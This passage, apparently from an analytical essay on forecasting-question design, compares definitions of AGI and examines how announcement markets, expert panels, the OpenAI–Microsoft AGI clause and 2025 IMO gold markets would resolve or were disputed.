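| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Median skilled adult | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | None | Ability |
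| *A Definition of AGI* | Well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities | None | Ability |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times human labor | Ability, in a product on sale |
| SAR | The best AI researchers, without AI | AI research | Left to the company's preference | Ability |
| TED-AI | Top experts | Virtually all tasks | None | Ability |

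Some of these definitions have no fixed order of difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 57% overall and 0% for storing long-term memories. A later model with the same weakness might still outperform most professionals at most of their tasks. Conversely, a machine that only matched a well-educated adult in all ten abilities would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test because it would not perform as well as a top actuary.

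### GPT-6 Astra under three definitions

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president said he thought AGI had arrived. He did not name a definition, and whether a resolver would agree depends heavily on which one they apply.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues) classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as an Emerging AGI. Astra is far more capable, so it is at least at that level. Some researchers would already count that as AGI. Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, sees generality and level of skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

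Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, Astra is almost certainly not AGI. The definition covers every non-physical occupation, and Astra would fail it by falling short on more than a tenth of the tasks in just one. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't settle the matter by themselves, because they don't show how a 90th-percentile professional would do on the same tests. But a model that still fails more than a quarter of computer tasks very probably falls short by that much in at least one occupation.

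It is unclear whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's own charter. Astra has no body, so if "economically valuable work" includes building, nursing and cooking, it is hard to see how the model could outperform humans at most of it. If only office work counts, the answer depends on whether "outperform" includes doing the same work faster. Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI when it was unfashionable, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do on his own, but does it faster. Two resolvers who agree on everything Astra can do could therefore reasonably rule differently, one answering Yes because they count speed and the other No because they require better work.

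### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

Wording also affects forecasts, and the best evidence comes from AI Impacts' surveys. In October 2023 the group wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each person was randomly assigned a version of a question. The people asked about HLMI and those asked about FAOL were therefore random samples of the same population, which makes the survey close to an experiment on wording.

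The HLMI forecast is based on 1,714 answers and the FAOL forecast on 774. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, along with the results of two earlier rounds.

| Round | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
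| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between the last two published rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the HLMI date moved 13 years closer. The gap between the two questions in 2023 was more than five times as large as that shift. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but it does not appear to have published them.

The forecasts also put FAOL decades after HLMI, though it should arrive no later. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too.

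The gap is just as plain in the raw data, so the way the researchers combined the answers doesn't explain it. Respondents asked for the probability of each milestone within 20 years gave a median answer of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). If those were market prices, a trader could sell an HLMI contract for 30 cents, buy a FAOL contract for 2 cents and keep the 28-cent difference whether both milestones happened or neither did. The trader would lose money only if machines could do every task but not every occupation.

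Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. One is that only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". This can't explain much of the gap. Since 2% is one-fifteenth of 30%, it could explain the whole drop only if respondents thought there was about a 93% chance of a disruption preventing the milestone within 20 years.

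The other difference is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all of them. If so, part of the 69 years comes from the earlier questions, and we can't tell from the survey how much comes from the words "task" and "occupation".

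Forecasts differed even for the same definition when the answer format changed. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by certain years. For HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. This happened even though AI Impacts had tested its questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, so careful drafting doesn't guarantee that a forecast won't depend on the wording.

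Adamczewski found that the HLMI date was reported far more widely than the FAOL date, and recommended merging the two into one forecast, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The merged forecast stops people from picking the date they prefer, but it is less useful to a question writer, who has to choose one wording for the resolver to apply.

Specialists can also mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap but gives an older definition of HLMI, under which machines can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The researchers surveyed in 2023 answered a question about every task. Under the older definition the gap would be unsurprising, because matching typical people in most jobs is much easier than outdoing them in every job.

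### When the forecasters differ as well

Comparisons between separate surveys are much weaker evidence about wording, because the respondents and dates differ too. Half of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected HLMI by 2030, compared with AI Impacts' date of 2047. The definition was essentially the same, so the difference must come mostly from who answered and when. Epoch's forecasters had chosen to take part in a forecasting exercise, and most were fairly junior people with some experience in AI.

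A disagreement about AI can also be mistaken for a difference in definitions. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 as the date for AGI, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. In November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. TED-AI has to beat top experts, whereas the institute's AGI has to beat only the 90th percentile. The AI Futures Project therefore forecast a milestone that was harder in that respect, yet expected it about two decades sooner. Some of the institute's other conditions, such as covering every occupation and being on sale, would push its date back, but probably not by 20 years. The two groups mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve, though the AI Futures Project had also seen several more months of evidence.

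The 2050 date assumes that AGI will exist before 2100. The institute asked experts for the probability of that, and then for the year AGI would arrive if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and, in that case, a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years.

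Even a definition this precise is hard to check. Applying it directly would require comparing an AI system with good professionals in every non-physical occupation, on nearly everything useful they do. The institute avoided that by asking whether more than half of its own panelists would agree that AGI exists, so its forecasts are about the panel's future opinion as well as about AI.

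## Resolving on a company's announcement or on expert agreement

Some questions resolve when a company announces that it has built AGI, and others when experts agree that AGI exists. The resolver only has to read statements, which is much easier than comparing an AI's work with that of human professionals. But forecasters have to predict how the company or the experts will use the term "AGI" as well as what the technology will do.

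When a question resolves on a company's announcement, its definition of AGI has very little effect on the outcome. A small Manifold market, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, describes AGI as a system that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. But it resolves Yes if OpenAI states on release that GPT-5 has achieved AGI, whether or not GPT-5 fits that description.

### Two announcement markets

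Polymarket's market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027 has a rule of three sentences, which ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces. Kalshi's market covers any company and has a longer rule, which appears on the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare under the title *When will any company achieve AGI?*

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Who must speak | OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" | Any publicly traded company, or a private one that at least two of the listed business news sources cover |
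| What they must announce | That OpenAI "has created" an AGI | Explicitly, that the company has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI |
| Phrases that don't count | None listed | "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI", unless the company also makes the explicit claim |
| Sources | Mainly OpenAI, but also "a consensus of credible reporting" | The company, its filings with the US securities regulator, and 19 news organizations |
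| Deadline | December 31, 2026 | Separate contracts for before 2029, 2030 and 2031 |
| Price of Yes in June 2026 | 12% | 64%, 71% and 73% |

AI companies often put a word next to "AGI" that weakens it, and Kalshi's list of excluded phrases addresses this. The list doesn't cover statements that weaken the verb instead. "I think we have achieved AGI" contains a required verb and none of the excluded phrases, so a resolver would have to decide whether an executive's opinion is an official announcement.

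Polymarket's rule leaves more room for interpretation. ClearMarket, which grades the wording of prediction markets, gave the rule a C because it relies on several sources and doesn't specify what happens if they conflict. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), a page on another tracking site, rated the same text's resolution risk as low and found no obvious warning signs, but events in September supported ClearMarket's assessment.

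Neither rule requires the announcement to be true. This matters more for Kalshi's market, because a publicly traded company of any size can trigger it. If a struggling listed software firm announced in a press release that it had developed AGI, that would probably satisfy the literal wording, and the company is one of the permitted sources. In Parallel's terms, the market would resolve spuriously.

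### What Greg Brockman said about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (*The New Stack*, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

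He was more direct at other moments. On whether Astra qualifies, he said "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves," but then added "I think we're there" (*Washington Post*, quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He also predicted that in a few years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and said "it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

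*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026) came out the next day, though Brockman had recorded it before the launch. In it, he was vaguer about which model counted as AGI. According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese-language summary for Wallstreetcn, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

Reporters described the same briefing differently. Constantin wrote that Brockman had told reporters Astra qualifies as AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, wrote that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide about Astra. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, contradicted Constantin's headline, writing that OpenAI "did not officially declare that it had built AGI". Three days after the launch, Kagi News (2026), an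 automated digest of other outlets' stories, reported without these hedges that OpenAI itself had said Astra crossed the threshold.

Under Polymarket's rule, the case for Yes is fairly good. A company's president is an official representative, a launch briefing is an official occasion, and "I think we're there" was a reply about AGI. The case for No is that Brockman gave a personal opinion, told readers to make up their own minds, and did not say yes when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. That last point makes it hard to call his remark an announcement.

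The better reading is No, but the clause about credible reporting makes it less certain. Most outlets agreed that Brockman thought AGI had arrived, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI had announced it. A resolver who treated agreement about Brockman's view as agreement that OpenAI had made an announcement would rule Yes. A similar clause helped resolve Polymarket's Cardi B market to Yes.

The answer is more clearly No under Kalshi's rule, because none of the quoted remarks is an explicit statement that OpenAI has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. But Axios is on Kalshi's list of sources, and Fried writes there that Brockman believes that OpenAI "has reached AGI". Those words are Fried's, so a resolver who read the article without checking the quotations could get the answer wrong.

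The table applies both rules to remarks from that week and to three invented ones.

| Statement | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman: "Welcome to the AGI era" | Probably No | No |
| Brockman: "I think we're there" | Arguable, probably No | Probably No |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia: "AGI has arrived" | No, he doesn't speak for OpenAI | No, he was not claiming that Nvidia had achieved it |
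| OpenAI's website: "We have built an AGI-level system" | Arguable | No |
| OpenAI's website: "We have developed AGI" | Yes | Yes |
| A small listed company's press release: "We have developed AGI" | No | Probably Yes |

If Manifold's GPT-5 market had been about Astra, its criteria would have favored Yes more. They count "statements from key executives" as official communications, so a resolver could not dismiss Brockman's words as merely personal. That would leave the resolver to decide whether "I think we're there" states that the model has achieved AGI.

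It is not clear how traders read the briefing. The Information, a technology news site, reported, probably in December 2025, that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year at 11% to 15%. Orrery recorded 14% on Polymarket on May 18, 2026, and ClearMarket recorded 12% on June 3. No published account appears to describe how either market moved in September, or to report that anyone proposed or disputed an outcome on Polymarket.

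Even a sharp rise in Polymarket's price would have been weak evidence of what traders in general believed. When Orrery looked in May, only $10 had changed hands in the previous day and the outstanding offers to buy and sell came to about $9,100, so a single enthusiast could have moved the price. The market's deadline is December 31, and a clear statement from OpenAI before then would make the argument about September irrelevant.

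### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, far larger sums depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Willison (2026) traces the arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, using the companies' public statements and press reports.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the AGI clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early ruling that AGI existed, and Microsoft from a late one. The public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter, which doesn't settle whether even GPT-6 Astra qualifies.

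In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial threshold the year before. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. This is easier to check than the charter's definition, but the reported condition was the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone might still have had to predict a system's earnings. Profits also depend on things other than intelligence. A modest system might pass because it had a billion paying customers, and a brilliant one might fail because competitors had driven prices down.

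The companies changed the procedure in October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not include the panel's membership, size, voting rules or test for AGI. In February 2026 the companies said that the "contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, so they evidently had a written definition, but they did not publish it.

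The panel's ruling would have had direct financial effects. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments were to continue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service would also last only until AGI. But its rights to the models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, so the companies had already made the term "AGI" less important to their agreement than it had been in 2019.

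On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of what was left of their AGI clause. OpenAI (2026) said in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The post never mentions AGI. Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Verge concluded the same. Brockman's answer at the Astra briefing supports their conclusion.

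This history is decent evidence that an undefined term is a poor basis for a financial agreement. Two companies with excellent lawyers and a strong interest in getting the wording right tried a profit threshold, then a panel, and then settled on fixed dates and a cap. OpenAI's stated reasons for the last change included "certainty" and "greater predictability". A date and a cap provide both, since the companies can't dispute whether a fixed date such as 2030 has been reached.

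The clause's removal is not evidence that the panel would have failed. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI never made a formal declaration for the panel to verify. The unpublished definition may have been quite precise. The companies also had other reasons to renegotiate and may have traded the clause away as part of a larger bargain, since the same amendment let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

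The consequences of an announcement also depended on the contract. A formal declaration in December 2025 would have sent the matter to the panel and put the revenue-sharing payments at risk. By September 2026 Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without those consequences. Polymarket's rule was the same on both dates, but a forecaster who understood the contract should have expected OpenAI's executives to speak more freely after April.

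### How much an announcement tells readers

The main advantage of an announcement rule is that it is quick to apply. If OpenAI published the sentence "We have developed AGI", a resolver could settle either market well within the 15 minutes that Metaculus prefers. An announcement could also reveal a model that the company keeps in-house, which outside tests would miss.

A company's interests can bias its decision to announce AGI. Kagi News noted that the Astra claim came as OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock flotation at $850 billion, and investors may pay more for a company that says it has built AGI. But Siegler thought such announcements would do nothing to calm a growing backlash against AI, and a company worried about regulators might avoid claiming AGI for the same reason.

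Companies might also stop using the term. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". If other executives come to agree with him, a company could build a system that nearly everyone would have called AGI in 2020 but announce it under another name, and neither market would count it.

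The formula for test lists applies here too, with *s* as the probability of a qualifying announcement if AGI arrives by the deadline and *f* as the probability of one if it doesn't. Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2029 was 64%. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a 20% chance of AGI by then, an 80% chance that some company will announce it if it arrives, and a 60% chance that some company will claim it anyway. Then

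P(YES) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.64.

This reader can accept Kalshi's price as exactly right and still think AGI unlikely. A Yes resolution would raise the reader's probability of AGI only from 20% to 25%, because AGI would have arrived in 0.16 of the 0.64 probability of Yes.

The spacing of Kalshi's prices also suggests that traders were forecasting something other than technical progress. The prices imply a 64% chance that a company will announce AGI in the two and a half years between June 2026 and the end of 2028. The price rises by only nine points between the 2029 and 2031 deadlines. If no company has announced AGI by the end of 2028, the implied chance of an announcement in the next two years is therefore 25% (nine of the remaining 36 points). That drop would be odd if announcements depended mainly on what AI can do, since AI should be much better by 2029. Perhaps traders expect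 companies either to claim AGI soon or to lose interest in claiming it. This is only a hint, because long contracts tie up traders' money for years, which can distort their prices.

Questions that resolve on a company's announcement are still useful to people who care about the announcement itself. An investor may want to know whether OpenAI will claim AGI before it goes public, and a regulator may want to know which companies are likely to make such claims. The questions are useful to them even if the claims are false. Someone who wants to know when machines will be able to do most people's jobs needs a different question.

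### Which experts, and how many

If a question resolves on whether experts agree that AGI exists, a company can't settle it with an announcement. Experts can look at a system's failures as well as its published scores, and they can consider abilities that nobody thought to test when the question opened. In principle, their judgment is better evidence of whether AGI has been reached than a press release is. But the question's author has to specify whose judgment counts.

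Manifold's market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 was to resolve Yes if its creator believed that AI had reached weak AGI and a majority of "industry experts" agreed. Traders asked what would happen if experts thought a system would pass a Turing test but nobody had run one, or if they called a system weak AGI although it couldn't finish Montezuma's Revenge. The creator admitted that "the majority of industry experts" was vague and promised to use common sense.

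One trader refused to bet on those terms because people in the industry would exaggerate what their products could do. The trader said it was "like asking the car salesmen how good the car is". The creator had the opposite worry, and basically expected AI to reach weak AGI in time but bet on No because the experts probably wouldn't recognize it. That was a bet on the judges instead of the event. The creator was also going to resolve the market while holding a position in it.

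Astra's release suggests how such a rule would work now. Huang said AGI had arrived, but Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and is a major partner of OpenAI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the model, saw meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Information Age asked two Australian academics. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, did not believe, based on the public evidence, that Astra had achieved AGI.

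A panel of executives might therefore have said Yes in September, while a panel of academics might have said No. But affiliation doesn't reliably predict a panelist's answer, since the four San Diego scholars who think AGI is already here work at a university.

Experts can also cast the same vote for different reasons. Walsh doubted that Astra had "matched all human cognitive capabilities", a far higher standard than the one in OpenAI's charter. Johnson objected that AGI has no definition stable enough to support a judgment. Someone who holds her view could vote No on every future system, however capable, until researchers agree on a definition. A resolver who only counted the votes would treat both as evidence about Astra's abilities, even though Johnson's was about the definition of AGI.

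The size of an expert panel matters most when opinion is divided. Suppose 45% of qualified experts think a system is AGI, and a resolver picks a random panel of them and goes by majority vote. The right answer to "Do most experts agree?" is No. The table shows how often the panel would say Yes.

| Panel size | Chance of a mistaken Yes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 43% |
| 15 | 35% |
| 101 | 16% |

A panel of three is not much better than a coin toss in this case. Three would be enough if only 10% of experts thought the system was AGI, because the panel would then be wrong about 3% of the time. A larger panel makes the count more accurate, but it can't correct for a biased choice of experts. For example, a panel of a hundred people from companies that sell AI would show precisely what people at those companies say, which may differ from what experts in general say.

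The Forecasting Research Institute's question is better than most on these choices because it specifies the panel and the threshold and includes a definition. A question about when AGI arrives should also specify whether the arrival date is that of the system's release or the experts' vote, as Metaculus tries to do in its weak AGI question.

An author can also require both an announcement and expert agreement, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in October 2025. An expert panel can then reject false announcements. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of building AGI by some deadline, and would announce AGI with probability 0.7 if it had built it and 0.3 if it hadn't. Suppose also that a panel would confirm a true announcement with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.1.

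| Rule | Chance of Yes | Chance that AGI has arrived, given Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement alone | 38% | 37% |
| Announcement and panel | 14% | 82% |

A Yes under the combined rule is far more informative, but the question misses AGI more often. With these numbers, it resolves No in 44% of the cases where the company has built AGI, compared with 30% for the announcement alone. Most of those misses happen because the company never makes the announcement, so the panel never meets. An author can avoid them by having the panel meet on a fixed date, whatever the company has said.

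## AI questions whose resolution was disputed

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an AI system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. Hardly anyone disputed the proofs, but forecasting questions about an AI winning IMO gold were still on course to resolve differently because their conditions on grading, release and dates differed.

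IMO contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems with pen and paper. Each problem is worth seven points. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 of 42 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions, and both systems scored exactly 35.

### The Yudkowsky–Christiano bet

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, discussed the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano wrote up their predictions in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance, and Christiano an 8% chance, that in one of the years from 2022 to 2025 an AI that already existed before that year's contest would be capable of winning gold "under time controls etc. of grand challenge". Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

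Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave a 16% probability to an AI winning gold, and Christiano gave 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

The "grand challenge" was the IMO Grand Challenge, a public call to build a gold-medal AI. Its rules required developers to open-source their system before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called that a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his estimate was for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". The bet's "etc." could therefore be read to include a release condition that Yudkowsky had already rejected, and the bet's deadline could be either the July contest or December 31.

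Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* is a market based on the bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. It resolves Yes if either man acknowledges that an AI has won gold. This rule favors Yes, because Yudkowsky could trigger a Yes by claiming he had won the bet, while a No required that neither man acknowledge an AI gold.

Traders disagreed about how the market should resolve months before the 2025 contest. One wanted to count a gold score by OpenAI's newest model on the 2024 problems, provided OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen them. Another, Eric Neyman, replied that if a model did this and no AI then won gold in 2025, the market should clearly resolve No, because the model did not exist before the 2024 contest. Christiano agreed with Neyman on Manifold and said he would judge only the 2025 contest.

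Christiano then posted much longer terms, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) called thorough. The newsletter's date shows that he posted them before the results. The table compares the main terms with what the two companies reported.

| Point | Christiano's terms | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | A company may grade its own answers if the result looks defensible; no partial credit | Three former IMO medalists, who had to agree | IMO coordinators |
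| Time | 4.5 hours for each day's problems | 4.5 hours a day | Within 4.5 hours |
| Attempts | Any number of drafts, but one final proof per problem and no choosing among many full attempts | Few details | Explored several solutions in parallel |
| Preparation | No changes after seeing the problems | A general experimental model, without tools or internet | Extra training, a set of past solutions and general hints |
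| Release | Not required | Not for several months | Trusted testers first, then paying subscribers |

The market was at 45% on July 12. OpenAI announced its result on July 19, soon after the closing ceremony, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that the price had jumped to 93%. The same commenter thought the result was "pretty close" to meeting the standards of the bet but didn't yet meet them. Another commenter thought it met Yudkowsky's version of the bet, which concerned technical capability.

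The first complaint was about grading. OpenAI had not worked with the IMO, and a reader of *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) found it murky that the company had awarded itself gold. Official judges might have taken off a point or two, and because OpenAI's score was exactly at the cutoff, losing one point would have put it below gold. Christiano's terms allowed self-grading, so this was a reason to read the proofs carefully but not to reject the result. The complaint mattered much less two days later, when Google announced an officially graded 35.

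The mathematician Terence Tao raised a harder problem about test conditions. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes him imagining a team leader who gives the students several days, lets all six work on a problem together, submits only their best answer and quietly withdraws if they fail. Students who might miss a bronze medal under normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these conditions. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand.

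This is a good reason not to rank the two systems against each other or against the students, but a weaker reason not to resolve the bet Yes. Christiano had allowed an AI to generate many candidate proofs and choose among them, and had said that one success would be enough even if a hundred companies tried. But the terms forbade a single company from making a hundred full attempts and reporting the best, and an outsider can't rule that out by reading the proofs. Official grading can't rule it out either, because it shows only that a proof is correct.

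Neither company had made its system public before the contest, so both would have failed the Grand Challenge. Under Christiano's terms, a credible public announcement was enough without a release.

AI Forecast Ledger, a site that grades public predictions about AI, marked the bet as a hit for Yudkowsky in June 2026. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) relies on Google's score, which avoids the argument about OpenAI. The verdict is correct under the bet's wording. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome less clear-cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved problem 6. But Christiano had given that event a separate probability, so it doesn't affect how the question about gold resolves.

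The medal was still weaker evidence of AI's abilities than bettors in 2022 probably expected it to be. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder. Christiano had foreseen this possibility, and estimated that an AI good at the more mechanical kinds of problem could win gold in 10% to 20% of years.

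One more sentence in 2022 would have prevented most of the dispute: "The developer must fix the system before the 2025 contest begins, may choose its own graders, and need not release the system." A rival market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, settled many details in advance. Its rules gave the AI the same time limit as students but no limit on computing power, banned internet access, accepted proofs in ordinary or formal language, excluded earlier Olympiads and gave developers a month to report. One trader still asked whether a system made of several models counted, and another asked whether the AI could have more than one try.

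### Hints and the public models

A smaller Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), covered the question that the release argument had left open. It was about whether members of the public could "use an AI model to produce solutions that would win gold" once the problems were online. Its definition of "publicly accessible" was lenient, requiring only that some people outside the lab had been able to run the model.

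OpenAI's and Google's experimental systems didn't qualify, but soon after the contest a paper reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on sale, could solve five of the six problems with the right prompting. On a literal reading this was a Yes, or at least there was a strong case for one, because the model was public, the problems were the right ones, and the criteria had no rule about prompts.

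The market's creator resolved it No on July 29, based mainly on an evaluation by MathArena, which tests models on new competition problems and had found no public model close to gold. The creator dismissed the paper because its authors had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. The creator argued that when the answers are online, researchers can unintentionally nudge a model toward them. In the extreme case, a person could paste in the solutions, ask the model to repeat them and report a perfect score.

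A trader objected that the ruling came too early because other people might still find prompts that worked. The creator then offered every Yes bettor double the payout of a Yes resolution if someone found a prompting method that won gold on the 2025 problems and exactly the same method, used with the same models, won gold or came close in 2026. This is a clever test of the ruling because nobody could have adapted a 2025 prompt to problems that didn't exist yet.

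The creator was probably right, since a February 2025 update to the description had stated that the market's purpose was to keep information about the problems from reaching the model. But the update didn't specify which prompts were allowed. It should have included the words "using a prompt and procedure that someone published before the contest". A similar market, Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, was open to the same dispute because its criteria allowed "equivalent performance on these problems after they are released".

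### Polymarket's Olympiad markets

Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* drew about $1 million in trades. The market would resolve Yes if any AI "gets a gold medal" at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. Its two resolution sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad (AIMO), which offers a prize for AI systems. The market would also resolve Yes if either source showed that an AI "has won the challenge/prize".

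That text has at least three readings. If "gets a gold medal" means scoring enough points for one, Google's official result was enough for a Yes. If it means winning the Grand Challenge or the AIMO prize, the July results were not enough. If it means receiving an actual medal, the answer is No for as long as the IMO admits only students.

The last trades priced No at 99.9 cents, so traders were almost certain the ruling would be No. That reading is defensible, because the named sources are the only ones in the rules. But it would have misled a reader who wanted to know whether AI could do Olympiad mathematics, much as Tradesports' missile contract misled anyone who wanted to know about the launch.

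The wording also distorted comparisons between markets before the contest. A trader on Manifold noticed that real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source AI. If so, much of the 40-point gap came from different rules rather than different forecasts of how good AI would be at mathematics.

Polymarket used the same event in a market called "Nothing Ever Happens: AI Edition", where Yes meant that nothing on a list had happened. Polymarket would resolve it No if any of these conditions came true between September 19 and December 31, 2025:

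- *Time* magazine names artificial intelligence its Person of 2025
- GPT-5 scores above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions
- "AI wins IMO gold medal"
- an AI model scores at least 90% on FrontierMath
- an AI scores at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles

The IMO takes place in July, so no contest fell within those dates. The July results arguably satisfied the third condition, but they came two months too early. Only a later test on old problems or a late announcement could meet the condition, and it's unclear from the text whether either would count. The text refers traders to two image files for the full rules. Yes last traded at 99.9 cents.

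At the end of 2025, traders thus expected both markets to resolve as though AI had not won Olympiad gold, the larger one because of the choice of sources and the other because of its opening date.

| Question | Must the AI be public? | Who or what decides | Position after the July results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the bet | No | Yudkowsky or Christiano | 93% after OpenAI's announcement |
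| Manifold, on public models | Yes | The market's creator | Resolved No on July 29, 2025 |
| Polymarket, on 2025 gold | Yes, if the Grand Challenge's rule applies | The Grand Challenge and AIMO | Last trades at 99.9% for No |
| Polymarket, "Nothing Ever Happens" | Not stated | Not stated for the IMO | Last trades at 99.9% for "nothing happened" |

Polymarket reused the two sources the following year for *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. Yes traded at 82 cents in June. By August, after several AI systems had reportedly earned perfect scores in the contest, an unofficial copy of the page showed Yes at between 15% and 22%. Trading was light, at about $10,000 in all, but the most likely explanation for the fall despite these results is that traders had read the rules more closely.

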